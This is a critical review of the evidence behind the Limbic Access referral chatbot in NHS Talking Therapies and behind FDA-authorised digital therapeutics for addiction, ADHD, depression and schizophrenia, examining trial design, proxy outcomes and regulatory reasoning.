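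The comparison group's reliable recovery rate of 27.4% is as puzzling as the chatbot group's 58%. Other NHS services had a rate of about 47% around that time. Everyturn's two groups combined had a rate of about 36%, so either these services were doing unusually badly or the researchers counted recovery differently. The paper describes a reliable fall on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, whereas the NHS requires a reliable fall on only one. That stricter rule could explain the comparison group's low rate, but it makes the chatbot group's high rate even harder to explain.

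An alternative explanation is that the people who chose the chatbot differed from other patients. They were less severely ill on average, and someone who finds a service's website and answers 21 questions may also be more committed to therapy than someone whose GP made the referral.

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for severity, but they measured severity by the level of treatment each patient received. This measure is crude, and clinicians normally decide the level of treatment at the assessment, after they have seen the chatbot's report. The researchers had no individual demographic data for the comparison group, so they could not adjust for age or ethnicity. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a difference in motivation between the groups.

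They also adjusted the recovery results for assessment length, waiting time, dropout and changes of treatment. The gap remained, and they took it as evidence of a separate benefit. But these are the main ways a referral tool might help. If shorter waits and better initial treatment choices do not explain the higher recovery rate, it is hard to see how the chatbot raised it, and a difference in who used the chatbot would produce the same pattern.

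The paper's best reply is a comparison, within the chatbot group, of the 20,860 patients who gave full clinical information with the 686 who did not. The two groups were similar in severity, age, gender, ethnicity, disability and previous treatment. The reliable recovery rate was 58.7% among those who gave the information and 46.9% among those who did not, a statistically significant difference (P=.02).

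That result is based on few patients. Only 153 of those who withheld the information had finished treatment, and about 72 of them recovered. At the other group's rate, about 90 would have recovered, so the finding depends on a difference of about 18 people. Patients who skip the questions may also be short of time or find painful subjects hard to face, and either could make therapy less successful. The authors acknowledge this possibility.

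The same comparison also contains evidence against the company's explanation. Clinicians had no extra clinical information about the patients who skipped the questions, yet 46.9% of those patients recovered, compared with 27.4% of people who came by other routes. Better information for clinicians cannot explain this 19.5-point difference, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the whole gap.

The evidence for the time saving is more convincing. Assessments took 40.6 minutes for chatbot users who answered the clinical questions and 52.8 minutes for those who skipped them, almost as long as for patients from other routes. One would expect this difference if clinicians no longer had to ask the same questions. But some of the saving may come from Everyturn's policy of booking shorter assessments for simpler cases, and the figures exclude time spent reading the report beforehand.

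The shorter wait for an assessment was probably due more to the booking calendar than to AI. Patients could use the calendar only after answering all the questions, and those who skipped the questions waited 20.2 days, longer than people who came by other routes.

Six of the eight authors worked for Limbic and held shares in it. A seventh was a paid consultant who also held shares, and the eighth worked for Everyturn. All eight therefore had a stake in the product or its use, though this does not make the results wrong.

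### Recovery across whole services

Looking at everyone in a service is one way to avoid the problem of who chooses to use the chatbot. If the chatbot merely attracted patients who would have recovered anyway, the service's overall recovery rate should not change. Rollwage and colleagues defended their results with this argument, citing an earlier analysis by Limbic's researchers.

That analysis used public NHS data on 58,475 patients who went through treatment at 18 services. For each service, the researchers took the three months up to the chatbot's launch as a baseline. They started the "after" period four months after launch because patients took an average of 119 days from referral to finish treatment.

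Reliable recovery rose from 47.1% to 48.9% in the services with the chatbot. In all other services over the same periods, it fell from 48.3% to 46.9%. The difference between the two changes is:

(48.9 − 47.1) − (46.9 − 48.3) = 3.2 percentage points

The services that adopted the chatbot started with a lower rate, so they may have had more room to improve. The researchers therefore compared each of them with services that had similar starting rates and similar changes in patient numbers, using the single closest match, the closest quarter of all services and the closest half. The chatbot services improved more in all three comparisons, and by about 3.1 points more than the closest half.

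This is better evidence than the comparison between patients, and it makes the doubled recovery rate much less plausible. About 30% of the patients who finished treatment in Everyturn's services had used the chatbot. If it had raised their chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, the overall rate would have gone up by about nine points, but the increase across the 18 services was a third of that.

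Even three points may be too high, because the 18 services belonged to only four providers, and one of these supplied 59% of the patients in the "after" period. If that provider had hired more therapists or improved its training in the same year, the overall result would have shifted. The statistical tests also treated each patient as an independent observation, which makes the result look more certain than data from four providers can justify. The researchers replied that a general difference in culture would affect a provider's recovery rate at all times, so it would not explain a change that coincided with the launch. This reasonably addresses lasting differences between providers, but other improvements made at about the same time could still explain the change.

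The argument about whole services also depends on the chatbot not changing who comes to them. Limbic's next study found that the chatbot brought in more people. If the newcomers had milder problems, that alone could have raised the recovery rate.

The researchers estimated that each extra recovery cost £104 to £207, assuming that the chatbot caused the entire gain. They estimated that achieving an extra recovery with more therapy sessions would cost £1,021. If the chatbot caused only a third of the gain, each extra recovery would cost £311 to £622, which is still cheaper than adding sessions. If the chatbot has no effect on recovery, the comparison is meaningless. As in the Everyturn study, the authors were a paid consultant and Limbic employees who held shares in the company.

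### More referrals, especially from minority groups

In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2023), Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues studied access instead of recovery. They used public data on about 129,400 patients referred to 28 services. Fourteen of the services had adopted Limbic Access, and the researchers matched each one to a service that offered an ordinary web form and had a similar number of referrals. They compared the three months before the launch with the three months after it. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2024.

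The headline result was a 15% rise in referrals to services with the chatbot, against 6% in those without it. *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, The Mental Elf's appraisal by a researcher outside the company, gives the published counts. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the chatbot services and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others. The increase in the chatbot services was therefore 17.5%, and the 15% figure seems to come from dividing the increase by the later total. If the chatbot services had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals in those three months.

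The increases were larger in some minority groups.

| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| All referrals (as published) | +15% | +6% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |

The 2023 preprint gave a rise of 235% for non-binary people, so summaries of the study differ depending on which version they use. That percentage is based on small numbers. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, 2026), the independent review carried out for NICE, gives an odds ratio of 2.95 for non-binary people (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 4.21). The true effect could therefore be anything from about a doubling to about a quadrupling of the odds relative to the matched services.

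Some of the change may come from record-keeping. If the chatbot asks about gender identity more consistently than a receptionist or a web form, a service will record more non-binary patients even if the same people come. More consistent recording would not explain the rise in total referrals.

Services that buy a chatbot may also be trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Habicht and colleagues replied that none of the services had introduced it as part of a wider digital programme and that the increase closely followed each launch. The services launched it on different dates, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. The researchers also repeated the analysis for self-referrals alone, to check that the increase did not come from GPs.

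It is less clear how much AI contributed to this, because the chat window opens by itself, while people usually have to look for a web form. An experiment added in the final version of the study randomly assigned participants to the personalised chatbot, an interactive chatbot without AI or a standard web form. The personalised chatbot got the best ratings for user experience. But The Mental Elf points out that participants only had to imagine referring themselves, and a good rating does not show that more people would complete a real referral.

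The authors also analysed 42,332 comments from people who had finished a referral and classed 89% as positive. Gender-minority and bisexual patients were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, although *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary in the same journal, notes that the web form involved no human either. Asian and Black patients were more likely to write that the questions had made them realise they needed help. However, the comments averaged 51 characters, and people who gave up halfway did not leave any.

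Sin, who declared no conflict of interest, also asked what happened to the extra patients after they were referred. The study could not show this because its three-month follow-up was shorter than the average time from referral to the end of treatment. It found no sign that waits had lengthened or that a smaller share of people got an assessment, but with only 14 services in each group, it could have missed a modest effect. More people asking for help is a benefit if the service can treat them, but it is only a proxy for recovery.

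Five of the six authors of the preprint worked for Limbic and held shares, and the sixth was a paid consultant.

### The suggested diagnoses and the randomised trial

Limbic advertises "92% diagnostic reliability" on its website. The usefulness of this figure depends on the diagnosis used for comparison. If a model is trained on the conditions that clinicians record, its suggestions can match their diagnoses nearly every time and still repeat their mistakes, such as suggesting depression for patients whose PTSD clinicians tend to miss. Agreement will also look better if clinicians see the model's suggestion before deciding.

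A stronger test would compare the suggestions with a thorough diagnostic interview by someone who had not seen them. NICE's clinical experts proposed a similar comparison to check the quality of the information the chatbots collect. NICE's evidence on Limbic Access included a validation study. But Fleeman and colleagues reviewed 13 published and unpublished studies of Limbic Access and Wysa's referral chatbot and found no relevant information on quality and accuracy.

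Limbic did set up a randomised trial of the prediction model, registered as NCT05495126. It randomly assigns patients to the standard chatbot or to a version that predicts their likely problems and offers the extra questionnaires. The target is 5,400 patients, according to the copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2022), a website that lists clinical trials. The main outcomes are:

- reliable recovery on the PHQ-9 and on the GAD-7;
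- whether the diagnosis at the first assessment matches the one at the end of treatment;
- the length of the assessment;
- the waits for assessment and for treatment.

Because the trial is randomised, its results should be more reliable than those of the earlier studies. However, a stable diagnosis is weaker evidence than a correct one, since a clinician may keep a wrong initial diagnosis to the end. Both groups use the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot is better than a phone call or a web form.

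It is also too small to detect an effect of the size that seems plausible. With 2,700 patients in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recovery of about four percentage points if everyone finished treatment. In the Everyturn study, only about 28% of chatbot users had finished when the researchers analysed the data. At that rate, the difference would have to be about seven points for the same chance of detection.

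Recruitment began in February 2023, and the trial was due to finish in December 2025. The registry entry, last updated in April 2025, contains no results, and none appear to have been published since.

Limbic has also run a larger observational study. The Health Research Authority's *Conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy* describes a plan to link people's answers to the chatbot with their treatment outcomes and to train models that predict the diagnosis. Veeva's *Evaluation of a conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy* gives the registry's count of 104,874 participants, and CenterWatch's *Evaluation of a Conversational Information Collection Tool to Access Talk Therapy* recorded the study as completed by January 2026. The study compares people who used the chatbot with people who used other routes, so it has the same weakness as the Everyturn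 study. A larger sample makes the estimated gap between the groups more precise but doesn't show what caused it.

Persuading individual patients to join a trial can be difficult. *Real world testing of an artificial intelligence conversational agent* describes a trial of a different product, Wysa's support app for people waiting for Talking Therapies, in which researchers screened 2,161 patients and randomised 76. For a referral chatbot, randomising services would be easier than randomising patients. Limbic's customers were already launching the tool at different times, so the NHS could have chosen at random which services went first, then compared recovery in services with the chatbot and those still waiting for it. About 670,000 people a year have a course of treatment in NHS Talking Therapies, enough to look for an effect of one or two points. The 60% of services not using Limbic Access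 in 2025 could still take part in such a study.

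## The FDA's first digital treatments, for addiction and ADHD

Limbic Access could reach patients without proof that it improved recovery because it only collects information. In the US, a company whose software claims to treat a psychiatric disorder normally has to give the FDA clinical evidence before the software reaches patients. The FDA set this pattern with reSET, an app for addiction authorised in 2017, and EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) authorised in 2020.

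The FDA did not authorise either product as an AI device. reSET delivers prewritten lessons. EndeavorRx uses an algorithm to adjust the game's difficulty as the child plays, but the FDA does not count it as AI.

### How one decision sets the terms for later products

Under American law, any new type of device starts in Class III, the high-risk class, and needs premarket approval, even if its actual risk is low. A company can avoid this with a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the device in a lower class. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024), a device belongs in Class II if the general rules for devices are not enough to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but extra conditions, called special controls, can provide it. The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide. The FDA took 60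 days for EndeavorRx, but Pear Therapeutics applied for reSET in May 2016 and did not get authorisation until the following year.

A successful De Novo request creates a category with its own regulation. A later company can then use the 510(k) route, which compares its product with the first one, called the "predicate". The new product must meet the same special controls, and any differences from the predicate must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Sleepio, the insomnia programme that NICE had recommended in 2022, entered the reSET category this way in 2024.

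| Special controls | Behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders (21 CFR 882.5801, created for reSET) | Digital therapy for ADHD (21 CFR 882.5803, created for EndeavorRx) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | Describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder, and validate the model as the device delivers it | Use a validated measure of the device's effect on ADHD or any one of its symptoms, and capture all adverse events |
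| Software | Detailed specifications, testing and hazard analysis, and documents showing that the software effectively implements the therapy | Full description of the software's functions, testing and hazard analysis |
| Warnings | Not a standalone therapy; not a substitute for medication | The same |
| Other labelling | Illustrated instructions, a list of compatible devices and, for doctors, a summary of the clinical testing | Illustrated instructions, the minimum operating system and, for doctors, a summary of the clinical testing |

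Neither regulation specifies a number of patients, a comparison group or a minimum benefit. The reSET rule, in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, does not specify an outcome either. The FDA's rule for fibromyalgia software, in CustomsMobile's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for the treatment of fibromyalgia symptoms*, is more specific and requires companies to evaluate whether patients' symptoms improve.

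In practice, "clinical performance data" means whatever evidence persuades the FDA's reviewers about a particular product. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a set of slides by an official who oversees psychiatric devices, lists what they look for: a randomised trial with a reasonable control group and good blinding, suitable outcome measures, and enough time to show a clinical benefit. Reviewers consider these factors, but they are not legal requirements. In 2023 and 2024, the FDA cleared two ADHD products based on new studies that had no control group.

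### The trial behind reSET

reSET teaches people in outpatient addiction treatment to recognise what triggers their drug use and plan how to avoid it. It has 61 short lessons based on CBT, most of them followed by quiz questions that the patient must answer correctly three times. The patient's clinician can see which lessons they have finished and any cravings or drug use they have reported. Patients also earn virtual rewards for completing lessons and for drug-free urine tests, and clinics can convert these into prizes. This use of rewards, called contingency management, is an addiction treatment in its own right.

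The FDA's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 507 patients to two groups for 12 weeks. One group had their clinic's usual treatment, about four to six hours of therapy a week. The other had two hours less therapy each week and used a desktop version of reSET. The main outcomes were abstinence in weeks 9 to 12, judged from urine tests and patients' reports, and the time until patients dropped out. Researchers counted missing abstinence data as a failure.

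| Outcome | Patients | Usual treatment | Less therapy plus reSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstinent in weeks 9–12 | All 507 | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Abstinent in weeks 9–12 | 399 whose main drug was not an opioid | 17.6% | 40.3% |
| Abstinent in weeks 9–12 | 108 whose main drug was an opioid | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Dropped out | All 507 | 36.5% | 27.8% |
| Dropped out | 399 whose main drug was not an opioid | 36.8% | 23.8% |

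Abstinence is a real patient outcome, and clinics already provided the comparison treatment. On both counts, this evidence is better than what NICE had for most of the products it allowed into NHS Talking Therapies in 2023.

People whose main drug was an opioid did worse with reSET, so the FDA left them out of the indication (the statement of who a product is for and what it does). Without them, the gap in abstinence grew from about 14 percentage points to about 23. Some of that increase could be chance, because removing the subgroup with the worst result always raises the average of those who remain. reSET also did much less for people who were still using drugs when they started. Across the whole trial, 10.1% of them were abstinent at the end, against 3.0% with usual treatment.

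The bigger problem is that only the reSET group could earn rewards. Each voucher carried either a message such as "good job" or a prize, usually worth about $1, occasionally $20 and rarely as much as $100. Rewards work even without an app, and a review of 74 randomised trials, *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021), linked them to more abstinence and better attendance. Unlike reSET's patients, those patients were taking medication for opioid use disorder, but *Treatment of stimulant use disorder*, a review of earlier reviews, also describes consistently positive results in people who use stimulants. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from the lessons.

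The FDA addressed this in reSET's label, which specifies use alongside a rewards system and includes a warning that the app has not been evaluated without one. But if a clinic does not choose its own rewards, the app defaults to virtual feedback, so some patients may have received less than the trial's participants did.

The FDA was also concerned that most patients had used the program mainly at the clinic, where they had extra contact with staff, but the benefit was still there among those who used it elsewhere. Its other concern was that the researchers had never tested the phone app Pear wanted to sell. The FDA accepted a side-by-side comparison showing that the app's content matched the desktop version.

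The FDA reasoned that any abstinence is valuable to people with addiction, that existing treatments often fail, and that patients who stay in treatment longer give clinicians more chances to treat their other conditions. The investigators attributed no adverse events to reSET. The trial did not track abstinence beyond 12 weeks, so it could not show whether patients relapsed after they stopped using the program.

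### reSET-O and time in treatment

A year later Pear obtained clearance for reSET-O, a version for people addicted to opioids, with reSET as the predicate. People using reSET-O also take buprenorphine, a medicine that replaces the opioid they are dependent on. Opioid users had done worse with reSET, but its trial excluded patients on replacement medication.

Pear's summary of the evidence, in Innolitics' *reSET-O* (2018), describes a 12-week trial with 170 patients. Everyone received buprenorphine, regular urine tests, rewards and a meeting with a clinician every other week. This avoided half the design problem in the reSET trial, because both groups could earn rewards while only one used the lessons. The main outcome was each patient's longest unbroken period without opioids or cocaine.

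Pear concedes in its summary that a clinically significant effect of reSET-O on abstinence "has not been established". But 17.6% of the patients who used the program dropped out, compared with 31.6% of the others, so about one extra patient stayed in treatment for every seven who used it. The FDA cleared the program "to increase retention" in outpatient treatment. SAMHSA, the US government's addiction and mental health agency, defined retention in *Emerging Practices* (2018) as the amount of time a patient participates.

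The app's official purpose is to improve retention, a process measure that serves as a proxy for patient outcomes. The FDA acknowledged that the app had not been shown to reduce illicit drug use or improve abstinence, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears App to Help Retain Patients in Treatment for OUD*.

Retention is a better proxy than most, because patients who leave treatment usually lose their medication. *Mobile telephone-delivered Contingency Management (mCM) to reduce heroin use*, a plan for a British trial, cites strong evidence that medicines such as buprenorphine reduce deaths and drug use. The app may save a patient's life by keeping them on buprenorphine, even if they sometimes use heroin.

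The same plan also shows that patients can stay in treatment without becoming abstinent. In England, only an estimated 46% of patients on such medication were abstinent from illicit opiates after three months, and 48% after six. The patients who stay because of an app may also be the ones who benefit least. A 12-week dropout rate can't show whether reSET-O saves lives or reduces overdoses, and a trial of 170 people was far too small to detect either effect.

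### EndeavorRx and a better test score

EndeavorRx is a game that children play on a tablet for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. They tilt the tablet to steer and tap the screen to hit targets. Practising both together, at the limit of the child's ability, is meant to strengthen attention.

The FDA's decision summary, in Innolitics' *EndeavorRx* (2020), relies mainly on the STARS-ADHD trial. Researchers at 20 American sites randomly assigned 348 children aged 8 to 12 who were not taking ADHD medication to EndeavorRx or a control game. The control was similarly engaging and rewarding but used different tasks and had no adaptive algorithm. Neither the families nor the researchers were supposed to know which game a child was playing.

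The main outcome was the score on the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), a computer test that measures the speed and consistency of a child's responses. To join, children had to score below −1.8. The average score rose by 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and 0.03 in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p=0.006).

The gain was modest. In more detailed results that the FDA (2023) published later, the EndeavorRx group's average score rose from −5.11 to −4.16, still far below the cut-off for joining the trial. The usual threshold for a meaningful change is 1.4 points, and 46.7% of the children who played EndeavorRx improved by more than that.

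Parents and clinicians also rated the children on seven scales covering inattention, hyperactivity, everyday impairment, working memory and overall improvement. The FDA found "no statistically meaningful difference" between the groups on these scales. Some averages were slightly better with EndeavorRx, and more of its users met the trial's definition of a response on the impairment scale, but the FDA redacted many of the figures. Total ADHD symptom scores in the EndeavorRx group fell by an average of 6.2 points, less than the 10 that Akili Interactive, the game's maker, cited as clinically meaningful.

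The FDA authorised EndeavorRx "to improve attention function as measured by computer-based testing". The indication adds that patients "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms, such as hyperactivity". This caveat is candid, but it omits that the trial also found no clear difference in rated inattention, the symptom a parent would most expect an attention game to help. The FDA's public announcement was less careful, describing EndeavorRx as "intended to improve symptoms associated with ADHD" (Mezher, 2020, *First video game-based treatment gets go ahead from FDA*).

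### Why the FDA accepted a test score

The FDA based its argument on five studies with more than 600 children in total. In these studies, 34.5% of treated children moved into the normal range on at least one objective measure of attention. Children whose TOVA scores improved also did better in reading and maths. The risks were small. Side effects related to the game, such as frustration or headaches, affected 50 of 538 users (9.3%), and none was serious.

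Much of this support is weaker than the main trial. A child with several chances to reach the normal range is more likely to reach it at least once by luck. On the main TOVA score, only 11% of the treated children in STARS-ADHD finished above zero, the threshold Akili used to count responders.

The reading and maths results came from STARS-Adjunct, in which all 206 children played EndeavorRx. Kollins, Childress and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication*, found that ratings of impairment improved after four weeks, by 0.7 points in children on stimulants and 0.5 in the others. The study had no control group, so these gains could reflect families' hopes for the treatment. The link between gains in attention and gains in schoolwork could also have another cause, because a child who is well rested on the day of the second assessment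 will probably do better on the attention, reading and maths tests.

The case against the decision is that families seek treatment because a child can't follow a lesson or finish homework, not because of a low TOVA score. Parents and clinicians answered questions about such difficulties in the trial, and their answers showed no clear benefit. The game's side effects are mild, but it takes more than eight hours over four weeks and may delay a treatment that works better. The FDA listed ineffective treatment, leading to worsening or uncontrolled symptoms, among the risks.

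In the FDA's defence, the indication covers only an effect on a test, and the game requires a prescription and is meant to accompany other care. Four weeks may also be too short for changes in attention to show up at home or school. But when researchers in South Korea tested another ADHD game, STAR RUCKUS, against a sham in 122 children, clinicians' ratings of symptoms improved over four weeks, according to *Multicenter randomized trial of a digital therapeutic game for executive function*. The FDA could reasonably have asked Akili for a similar result before authorisation.

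### How the first ADHD decision became a benchmark

The EndeavorRx decision made it easier to obtain clearance for later products on the same proxy.

| Product and year | Ages | New study | People enrolled | TOVA gain | Gain in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndeavorRx (2020) | 8–12 | Randomised, control game | 348 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| EndeavorRx (2023) | 13–17 | No control group | 162 | 2.64 | – |
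| EndeavorOTC (2024) | 18 and over | No control group | 221 | 6.46 | – |
| Prismira (2025) | 22–55 | Randomised, sham control | 560 | 1.09 | 0.30 |

Akili justified testing teenagers without a control group by arguing that TOVA scores show little or no placebo effect and that the first trial had already proved the game's effectiveness. The control group's scores in that trial stayed flat, which supports the first point. But the teenagers gained almost three times as much as the younger children, and without a control group it is impossible to tell whether the game worked better for them or something else raised their scores. The labels warn of a possible placebo effect in both uncontrolled studies. Innolitics' *EndeavorOTC* (2024) reports a main result based on 153 of the 221 participants for EndeavorOTC, a nonprescription version for adults.

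Prismira, a set of games from Lumos Labs, is the clearest example of how a predicate can lower the standard. In its clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Prismira* (2025), Lumos acknowledged that the average gain of 1.09 points was below the 1.4-point threshold for a meaningful change, but pointed out that it was still "notably greater" than EndeavorRx's 0.93. Once the control groups' gains are subtracted, however, Prismira's effect is smaller than EndeavorRx's, at 0.78 points against 0.90.

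Lumos also limited its "intent-to-treat" analysis to the 456 people who had completed the treatment and follow-up, although a true intention-to-treat analysis would have included all 560. However, clinicians who did not know which games people had played rated overall improvement as greater with Prismira (p=0.0087), and that rating is closer to a patient outcome than anything the TOVA measures. The groups did not differ significantly on the other symptom and functioning scales.

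The wording of the indication changed too. EndeavorRx is indicated to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing" in children with "a demonstrated attention issue". Prismira is indicated "to improve attention function" in adults with ADHD, and the test appears only in the next sentence of the indication.

### Authorised but hard to sell

FDA authorisation did not oblige American insurers to pay. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to cover its products. Akili turned to selling directly to adults. It first offered EndeavorOTC under a temporary FDA policy of enforcement discretion, then obtained clearance in June 2024 after "a rocky year" (Boyle, 2024, *Akili’s Endeavor FDA cleared for OTC use in adults with ADHD*). Users pay a monthly or annual subscription, according to the Digital Therapeutics Alliance's *DTx Product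 Profile*, and can try to claim the cost from a tax-free health spending account.

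## FDA clearances for depression and schizophrenia

In March 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a smartphone app for depression, although its main trial had narrowly missed its primary endpoint, the measure chosen in advance to judge success. In 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, an app for schizophrenia, with Rejoyn as its predicate. Motivista's trial met its endpoint. Both apps were cleared through the 510(k) pathway in the category the FDA had created for reSET. They deliver structured courses of lessons and activities, and neither is a generative AI therapist.

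### Rejoyn's near miss

The drug company Otsuka and the software company Click Therapeutics developed Rejoyn for adults already taking an antidepressant. The course has 18 sessions over six weeks. In each session the patient looks at a series of faces, tries to remember the emotions they showed, and then takes a short CBT lesson. Text messages reinforce the lessons.

The Mirai trial recruited people whose antidepressant had not helped enough. Researchers randomly assigned 386 of them to Rejoyn or a sham app, and everyone stayed on their medication. Sham users had to remember shapes instead of faces, which took the same amount of time. They had no CBT lessons, so Rejoyn users had more to do in each session. Researchers therefore can't separate the effects of the faces, the lessons and the extra time.

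The main outcome was the six-week change in score on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which runs from 0 to 60. A clinician who did not know which app the patient had used scored the symptoms. Patients' average score at the start was 28.4. The main analysis covered the 354 people who had used their app at least once and had a later MADRS score.

| Average improvement at six weeks | Rejoyn | Sham | Difference | p-value |
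|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRS, main analysis group (354) | 9.03 | 7.25 | 1.78 | 0.0568 |
| MADRS, all randomised patients (386) | 8.78 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.0211 |
| PHQ-9, main analysis group | 6.68 | 5.10 | 1.58 | 0.0029 |
| Clinician's rating of severity (1–7), main analysis group | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.0098 |
| GAD-7, main analysis group | 3.41 | 2.64 | 0.77 | 0.0705 |

To succeed, the trial needed a p-value below 0.049 in the first row. It got 0.0568, so it did not meet its primary endpoint.

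The result for all randomised patients was statistically significant, and the researchers had planned that analysis in advance as a supporting one. Drug trials often use it as the main analysis, and Mirai would have counted as a success if Otsuka had done the same. But researchers name one main analysis beforehand so that they can't pick the most favourable one later. The wider analysis also filled in missing scores with statistical estimates, and an effect does not usually grow when a trial adds back people who barely took part.

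The secondary measures mostly favoured Rejoyn, including patients' own PHQ-9 answers. Otsuka did not adjust these tests for the number of comparisons, which increases the risk of a chance finding. In the main analysis group, MADRS scores fell by at least half in 28.4% of Rejoyn users and 20.4% of sham users. Remission rates were 17.0% and 13.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Otsuka's summary to the FDA gives a generous account of how long the benefit lasted, saying that the effect "persisted past Week 6". Both groups kept improving, but the gap between them shrank from 1.78 points at week 6 to 1.03 at week 10. Otsuka also wrote that the effects were larger in patients who completed at least 12 sessions. At week 6, those patients' advantage over the sham group was 1.74 points, slightly less than in the main analysis, but by week 10 it was larger than the whole group's.

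The investigators attributed no side effects to Rejoyn, and no patient left the trial because of side effects. Six Rejoyn users and nine sham users had clinically important suicidal thoughts or behaviour during treatment. These results are reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Click Therapeutics announced the clearance by reporting that Rejoyn users had improved "from baseline". So had the sham group, by about 80% as much.

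### How a missed endpoint led to clearance

The applicant writes the 510(k) summary, so the published reasoning is Otsuka's. The company argued that Rejoyn and reSET have the same intended use because both are computerised behavioural therapies for psychiatric disorders. It treated the difference between depression and addiction as a difference in the patients studied. It then compared the technology, noting that both products run on a phone and teach CBT in short lessons. Rejoyn has no portal where a clinician can follow the patient's progress, and it can't alert the prescriber if symptoms get worse, so Otsuka put warnings about this in the labelling.

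Otsuka then had to show that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. It relied on Mirai, citing the consistent direction of the results across several scales and two earlier studies of the faces exercise. It concluded that Rejoyn met the category's special controls and had a "positive benefit-to-risk ratio".

Those controls do not require a trial to meet its primary endpoint, so the FDA could consider the evidence as a whole. In its clearance letter, the FDA found Rejoyn substantially equivalent to its predicate but did not mention the Mirai trial or explain why the missed endpoint was acceptable.

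The comparison with reSET, an addiction app, added almost nothing to the evidence that Rejoyn works, because evidence that one app helps people stop using cocaine doesn't show that remembering faces relieves depression. Support for Rejoyn's effectiveness had to come from studies of Rejoyn and its exercises.

The FDA had been more cautious with reSET-O. Its effect on abstinence was unproven, so the FDA cleared it only for keeping patients in treatment. Rejoyn's indication has no such limit and reads "intended to reduce MDD [major depressive disorder] symptoms". The indication would have been fairer to prescribers if it had mentioned the uncertain result on the main scale.

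### Motivista and the CONVOKE trial

Motivista, known during development as CT-155, is a 16-week programme for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, pleasure and interest in other people. Antipsychotic drugs are the standard treatment for schizophrenia, but the FDA has not approved any drug specifically for these symptoms. Motivista has 44 lessons, 17 goals, daily check-ins, and exercises in social skills and challenging defeatist thoughts.

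The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database shows that the agency received Click's application for Motivista on 16 December 2025 and cleared the product on 30 July 2026. The trade press reported the clearance in October. Kuntz's *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (2026) correctly described it as a clearance. The pharmaphorum article *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026) called it an "approval", but Motivista had not gone through premarket approval.

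Click's summary, published by the FDA (2026), describes the CONVOKE trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 457 adults on stable antipsychotic medication to Motivista or a control app with educational lessons about schizophrenia. The main outcome was the change in score after 16 weeks on the nine-item motivation and pleasure part of the Clinical Assessment Interview for Negative Symptoms (CAINS-MAP). The average score at the start was 26.3. As in Mirai, the raters did not know which app each participant had.

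| | Mirai (Rejoyn) | CONVOKE (Motivista) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 386 | 457 |
| Main outcome | MADRS at 6 weeks | CAINS-MAP at 16 weeks |
| Average improvement with the product | 9.03 | 6.8 |
| Average improvement with the control app | 7.25 | 4.2 |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 1.78 (−0.05 to 3.60) | 2.6 (1.20 to 4.00) |
| p-value | 0.0568 | 0.0003 |
| Primary endpoint met? | No | Yes |

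This evidence is much stronger than Rejoyn's. The main analysis included the 400 patients who had at least one follow-up score. Click reached the same conclusion when it repeated the analysis for all 457 patients, using estimates for the missing scores, and when it varied its assumptions about patients who had dropped out. Almost all of the advantage over the control app (2.5 points) had appeared by week 8.

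The comparison was less even than it looks. *Results from CONVOKE*, a conference poster (Pratap, Lakhan and colleagues, 2025), reported that Motivista users spent a median of eight minutes a day in the app, compared with two minutes in the control group. The control group opened its app on more days, so it did not lack reminders or routine, but it received much less of whatever benefit comes from simply spending time on a structured activity. The review *Integrating Evidence Generation and Commercialization in Digital Medicine* advises researchers to report exposure to the control as carefully as exposure to the treatment.

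Patients improved in their relationships and leisure activities, but the improvement in work and study was modest and similar in both groups, according to Psychiatric News' *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (2026). Four in five participants were unemployed when the trial began. Click's summary lists social functioning and patients' own ratings of improvement among the secondary outcomes but gives no results for them. Those results would best show whether a lower CAINS-MAP score makes a difference to patients' lives.

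Adverse events were less common with Motivista (7.9% of participants) than with the control app (11.7%), and none of the serious ones was related to treatment. One Motivista user had two brief episodes of worsening psychosis, which the investigator judged possibly related to the app, though Click disagreed. Hallucinations, delusions and other "positive" symptoms changed by about the same amount in both groups. Seven Motivista users and four control users reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour after the trial began. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to be sure.

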